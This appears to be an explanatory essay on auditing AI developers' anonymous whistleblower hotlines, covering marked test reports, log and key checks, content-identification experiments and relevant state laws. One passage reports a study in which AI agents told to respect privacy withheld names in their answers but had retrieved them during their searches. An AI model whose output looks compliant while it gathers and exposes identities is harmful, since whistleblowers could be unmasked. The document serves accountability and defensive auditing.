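Employees deciding whether to use a hotline usually have little to go on except the developer's description of it. An outside auditor with access to the developer's and vendor's systems could check much of that description. Nobody appears to have published a procedure for doing this at an AI company, but an auditor could assemble a five-step one mostly from ordinary security and compliance work. The exception, measuring how often readers can recognise an author from a report's contents, is only a proposal adapted from experiments on other kinds of text.

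| Step | Closest existing practice | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List the claims made to staff | AIWI's reviews of published policies | Assurances that managers give in conversation |
| Send marked test reports and search for their traces | Security tests, such as 7ASecurity's check of SecureDrop's access log | Logs outside the search, and settings that change later |
| Read contracts, settings, retention schedules and lists of key holders | Compliance audits | What a court may order |
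| Find out who read the original text and who looked for its author | Reviews of access to sensitive files | Suspicions that nobody recorded |
| Measure how often analysts can name an author from the contents | Experiments on court rulings and interviews | How well a real manager would do with a real report |

### Listing the claims

The auditor starts by collecting everything the developer has told staff about anonymity, including the policy, training slides and the vendor's welcome screen. For each statement, they ask who supposedly cannot identify the reporter, and from what information. For example, they would list OpenAI's assurance about metadata as a claim about the employer, not the vendor.

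The auditor would have to ask Anthropic what its "cannot unmask" promise covers. If it covers only what the vendor passes on, the auditor can test it, and Anthropic should state that limit when it makes the promise to staff. The auditor could reject a promise of "complete anonymity" without testing it, because no operator controls what readers can infer about the author.

Most existing reviews examine only documents. AIWI evaluated OpenAI's 2024 policy by comparing it with the EU's whistleblower directive and Transparency International's principles, and by cross-checking it against what companies had told the Future of Life Institute. This method can show that a policy lacks a promise, but not whether the company keeps the promises it has made.

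Some claims are easy to test. For example, one former insider told AIWI that managers learn who has taken whistleblowing training. To check this, an auditor could enrol a tester on the course and look at what the tester's manager receives.

### Sending marked test reports

Next, the auditor sends reports through the hotline and looks for traces of who sent them. Each report mentions an invented project whose name appears nowhere else in the company's files. The auditor also notes the device, account, network address and exact time used to send each report. A search for the project's name would find a draft that the company's AI assistant had saved. Network logs of an encrypted connection don't normally contain the text, so the auditor has to search them for the address and time.

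Testers should send some reports from company laptops, in the office and at home, and others from personal phones and computers. They should make a few reports by telephone and include in a few a file whose metadata contains a made-up account name. The testers need ordinary staff accounts and laptops, or the company's usual monitoring may not apply to them.

Two people then search separately. One has only what the company received and tries to identify the sender from it, as a curious investigator might. The other knows every sender's device and address and searches each system for traces of them. This second search can find a record that nobody has yet connected to a report but that a litigant could use later.

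To check that the search works, the auditor should send one report by a route that certainly leaves a record, such as email from a staff account. If the searchers cannot find that report, their failure to find the others is only weak evidence of anonymity.

The number of reports also limits what the auditor can conclude. Suppose none of 20 reports from personal devices leaves a trace. If 14% of such reports were traceable, the chance of this result would still be about 5% (0.86²⁰), so it is compatible with roughly one report in seven being traceable. In practice, a logging setting tends to affect every report or none, so the auditor may learn little more from 20 identical reports than from one. The auditor can learn more by varying the browser, the time of day and the attachments.

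Vendors can make the search harder by requiring advance notice, as NAVEX's British contract does with its 30-day notice period. If a vendor deleted network addresses after two weeks, an auditor who sent all the test reports before giving notice would find none and might wrongly conclude that the vendor never kept them. The auditor can avoid this by continuing to send reports until the morning of the visit.

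The developer's security team should not know the test dates, since somebody could switch off a log for that week. A director can authorise the test instead. The test reports should accuse no real person, and one member of the compliance team should know the project names used in them and stop each case before anyone schedules interviews. Test reports should never go to a regulator's hotline, where they would take staff time away from real reports.

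An administrator could turn on logging the day after the auditor leaves. Unannounced repeat audits during the year would help, as would recording every settings change in a file that administrators cannot edit.

### Contracts, settings and keys

A test report does not trigger every kind of access, so the auditor should also check the vendor contract for any clause that lets the employer obtain connection data. The auditor should then ask the employer and the vendor for a list of past requests for that data.

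The auditor can compare the retention schedule with the oldest record in the system. If the vendor says it deletes connection data after seven days and the auditor finds an entry that is months old, either the deletion isn't working or someone has suspended it, perhaps for a lawsuit.

The auditor should also test in practice who can decrypt reports. A policy may name two people who can open them while an administrator holds an undisclosed recovery key. The auditor can ask that administrator to try to open a marked test report, which puts no real reporter at risk.

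The auditor can state which records exist today and who holds them, but cannot tell from the contract or the settings what the vendor might be legally compelled to do. A court could order the vendor to start logging visits tomorrow and forbid it to tell anyone.

### Who read the report, and who looked for its author?

Once the company has received a marked report, the auditor can follow it through the case system, email and meeting papers, and list everyone who got the original wording. Some of those people may not be on the policy's list of authorised staff.

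An auditor needs a reliable record of access to tell who has read a report. In its 2025 scores, the Future of Life Institute gave Meta 5 points out of 10 for a secure case-management system with a full audit trail, and gave the other seven developers 0. Those seven may keep records that they haven't described publicly.

Only people who have seen the report should know the invented project name, so if someone types it into the company's document search or AI assistant, the auditor can find the query and ask about it. There may be a good reason for the query, because investigators have to look for evidence. It would be much harder to justify someone asking, an hour after the report arrived, for a list of employees who had visited the hotline page that day.

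The auditor should check what an AI tool looked up as well as what it answered. When Wen and Li instructed AI agents to respect privacy, the agents' average accuracy in naming people fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the agent had retrieved it during its searches, so an investigator could have read it in the search history.

For real reports, the auditor should examine only the searches that investigators ran. Examining the records of who visited the hotline would repeat the kind of search for the author that the audit is meant to detect. A manager who guesses the author's identity and tells nobody leaves no evidence for the auditor to find, and asking managers whom they suspect could start them guessing.

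### Measuring identification from content

Even if all these checks find nothing, colleagues may still recognise an author from the facts in a report. To measure how often this happens, the auditor needs reports with known authors and therefore has to invent them. Wen and Li did this with their synthetic interviews, then checked that they were realistic by asking 30 people to judge a mixture of 50 real and 50 synthetic ones. The judges were right 49.3% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. An auditor should not show real hotline reports to outsiders, but could ask the compliance staff who already handle them whether the synthetic ones look plausible.

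The test could use volunteers from five teams of eight people. For each team, the auditor invents incidents and decides who attended each meeting, who opened each file and who heard about it later. For each of 40 reports, the auditor picks an author at random, who writes a page in their own words. The analysts don't know how many reports any one person wrote, so they cannot identify anyone by elimination.

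The analysts should come from outside the company, because the exercise would otherwise teach managers how to identify reporters. They receive the information a manager would normally have, such as the organisation chart, calendars and minutes recording who objected to what, with the invented incidents added. For each report, they name the one person they think most likely wrote it and say how confident they are.

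*Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* (Evert, 2025) describes a comparable test on German court rulings. Six people tried to identify those involved in ten anonymised rulings, spending up to 35 minutes on each. They identified no individuals, but they did identify an insurance company from the format of a case reference and a city from its rent index. They also produced many false matches, including one based on press coverage of a similar accident that had happened exactly a month from the date in the ruling.

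Those six were strangers searching the web, so their failure is weak evidence that a manager who already knows the team would fail too. Their mistakes are a good reason to count wrong names as well as right ones. Evert also considers it impossible to estimate the size of the anonymity set for free text, because what readers already know is hard to measure. Counting successful identifications avoids that calculation, but the result depends on what the auditor tells the analysts.

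Suppose the analysts name the right author for 22 of the 40 reports, a success rate of 55%. Guessing at random among eight people would get about five right, and the chance of getting 22 or more right is less than one in a billion. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 40% to 69% if the reports are independent. If results within a team were so similar that the 40 reports held only as much information as 20 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 34% to 74%.

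With either interval, a developer with similar teams should not tell staff that nobody can work out who wrote a report. The analysts used no computer logs, so the result doesn't contradict a claim that the employer does not hold the name. Managers' success rate with real reports could be higher or lower than 55%, because managers know their teams better than the analysts do, but real reporters may be more careful about what they reveal. If the analysts had to give a name every time, they also named the wrong person 18 times.

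The result also depends on how the auditor chooses the authors. If the auditor picks them at random, someone who objected at a meeting is no more likely than anyone else to have written the report, so analysts who suspect the objector will often be wrong. In practice, objectors probably report more often than their colleagues. The auditor could run a second round in which objectors write half the reports, and publish both results along with that assumption.

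The same test can measure whether a remedy such as editing works. A second group of analysts could read only the edited summaries that the compliance team gives to technical experts. If they identified 12 of the 40 authors (30%, with an interval of about 18% to 45%), editing would probably have helped, but the analysts would still have done better than chance.

If a developer offers old hotline reports as more realistic material, the auditor should refuse them. The analysts would be trying to identify people who used the hotline because it promised not to expose them. If a report was truly anonymous, nobody could score the analysts' answers because nobody would know who wrote it. A wrong answer could still harm the colleague it named.

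### Risks the auditor creates

An auditor who interviews past reporters, or sees their addresses in a log, becomes another person who can identify them. A court might demand the auditor's notes, and an auditor generally cannot claim the privilege that a reporter's lawyer has. Writing "the firewall log contained 31 days of addresses" is safer than copying any of the addresses. The auditor also holds the list of who wrote each synthetic report, and should destroy it after scoring, in case somebody mistakes an invented complaint for a real one.

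The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in 2026, which will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers. A developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict their notes and copying. Those limits exist to protect secrets, but they would also keep reporters' identities off the auditor's laptop. However, the company's door records may show which employees visit the auditor's room at the office, so interviews should take place elsewhere.

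Auditors also have a financial reason to please the developer that pays them. The Illinois Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year.

California has its own rules for AI auditors. An earlier version of its bill AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The official digest of the final version, on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer afterward might therefore be tempted to be lenient.

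Published figures can also expose people. Suppose an auditor publishes that staff made 14 reports last year, eight about workplace conduct and five about expenses. Readers can work out that one report was about something else. A team that already suspects someone complained about its safety test may take this as confirmation. The auditor could instead publish ranges or combine several years.

AIWI wants developers to publish data on how their whistleblowing systems perform, including the share of whistleblowers who left the company after reporting. If there were only two whistleblowers, that figure could identify both of them. A company also can't normally calculate it for anonymous reporters unless it knows who they are. An auditor who found such a figure should ask how the company calculated it.

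### Wording the result

A finding based on these invented results might read:

In March 2027, the auditor sent 30 marked reports through the web hotline, ten from company laptops and 20 from personal devices. The company's network logs recorded all ten visits from its laptops. The auditor found nothing in the systems listed in the annex that linked the other 20 reports to their senders. The vendor did not allow a search of its hosting provider's logs. In a separate exercise, outside analysts correctly identified who wrote 22 of 40 invented reports from teams of eight. The auditor cannot say whether any manager has guessed the identity of a real reporter, whether settings have changed since March, or what a court could order the company or vendor to disclose.

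The company might shorten this to "independently verified as anonymous", which would leave out the laptop records, the unsearched logs and the 22 authors the analysts named. The audit contract should therefore let the auditor veto any public summary. An accurate short version for staff would be: "Use a personal device. We found no sign that the company can trace a report sent from one, but colleagues may recognise you from what you write."

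### Would current audit rules cover a hotline?

The Illinois Act (SB 315), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel much like California's. From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor only has to check compliance with Section 10, which covers the developer's published safety framework. The anonymous channel is in Section 20, so an auditor could complete the required work without examining it.

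An auditor could test anonymity claims indirectly in two ways. First, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which could include how staff raise concerns. Second, the developer's framework must describe its internal governance practices, and the developer must comply with it. If the developer included its promises about the hotline there, the auditor would have to check them, and materially false statements about keeping them could bring a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. The listed fines do not cover failing to provide an anonymous channel.

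The Act also exempts some staff reports from public records requests, but it refers to reports "made under Section 30", which has nothing to do with reporting. This is probably a drafting error. Until the legislature corrects it, the exemption may not protect staff who report to the state.

NetChoice, an industry group, argued in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. For a hotline, NetChoice's objection applies mainly to the content test, because searching logs for a marked report is familiar work for a security firm.

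California's new audit laws probably do not cover anonymous reporting channels, because a channel is a duty of the company and not a feature of any model. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and a companion bill, SB 813, in September 2026. From 2029, AB 1405 allows only auditors on a state register to carry out a "covered AI audit". SB 813 deals with how outside organisations assess whether AI systems and models comply with state law, CIO Dive reported. AB 1405 would still be useful if a registered auditor tested a channel, because it forbids auditors to retaliate against their own staff for certain kinds of whistleblowing. A member of that staff might be the first outsider to notice that a developer had been trying to identify someone who reported anonymously.

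AIWI refers companies to ISO 37002, the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems, for what a policy should contain. The standard consists of guidelines, so a company can say it follows them without anyone having tested whether its reporters can be identified.

A developer would therefore have to commission most of this work voluntarily. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, whereas none of the six AI developers on AIWI's list publishes outcomes. Anthropic could include these tests in the external reviews it has promised, and AIWI offers companies free help finding suitable auditors.
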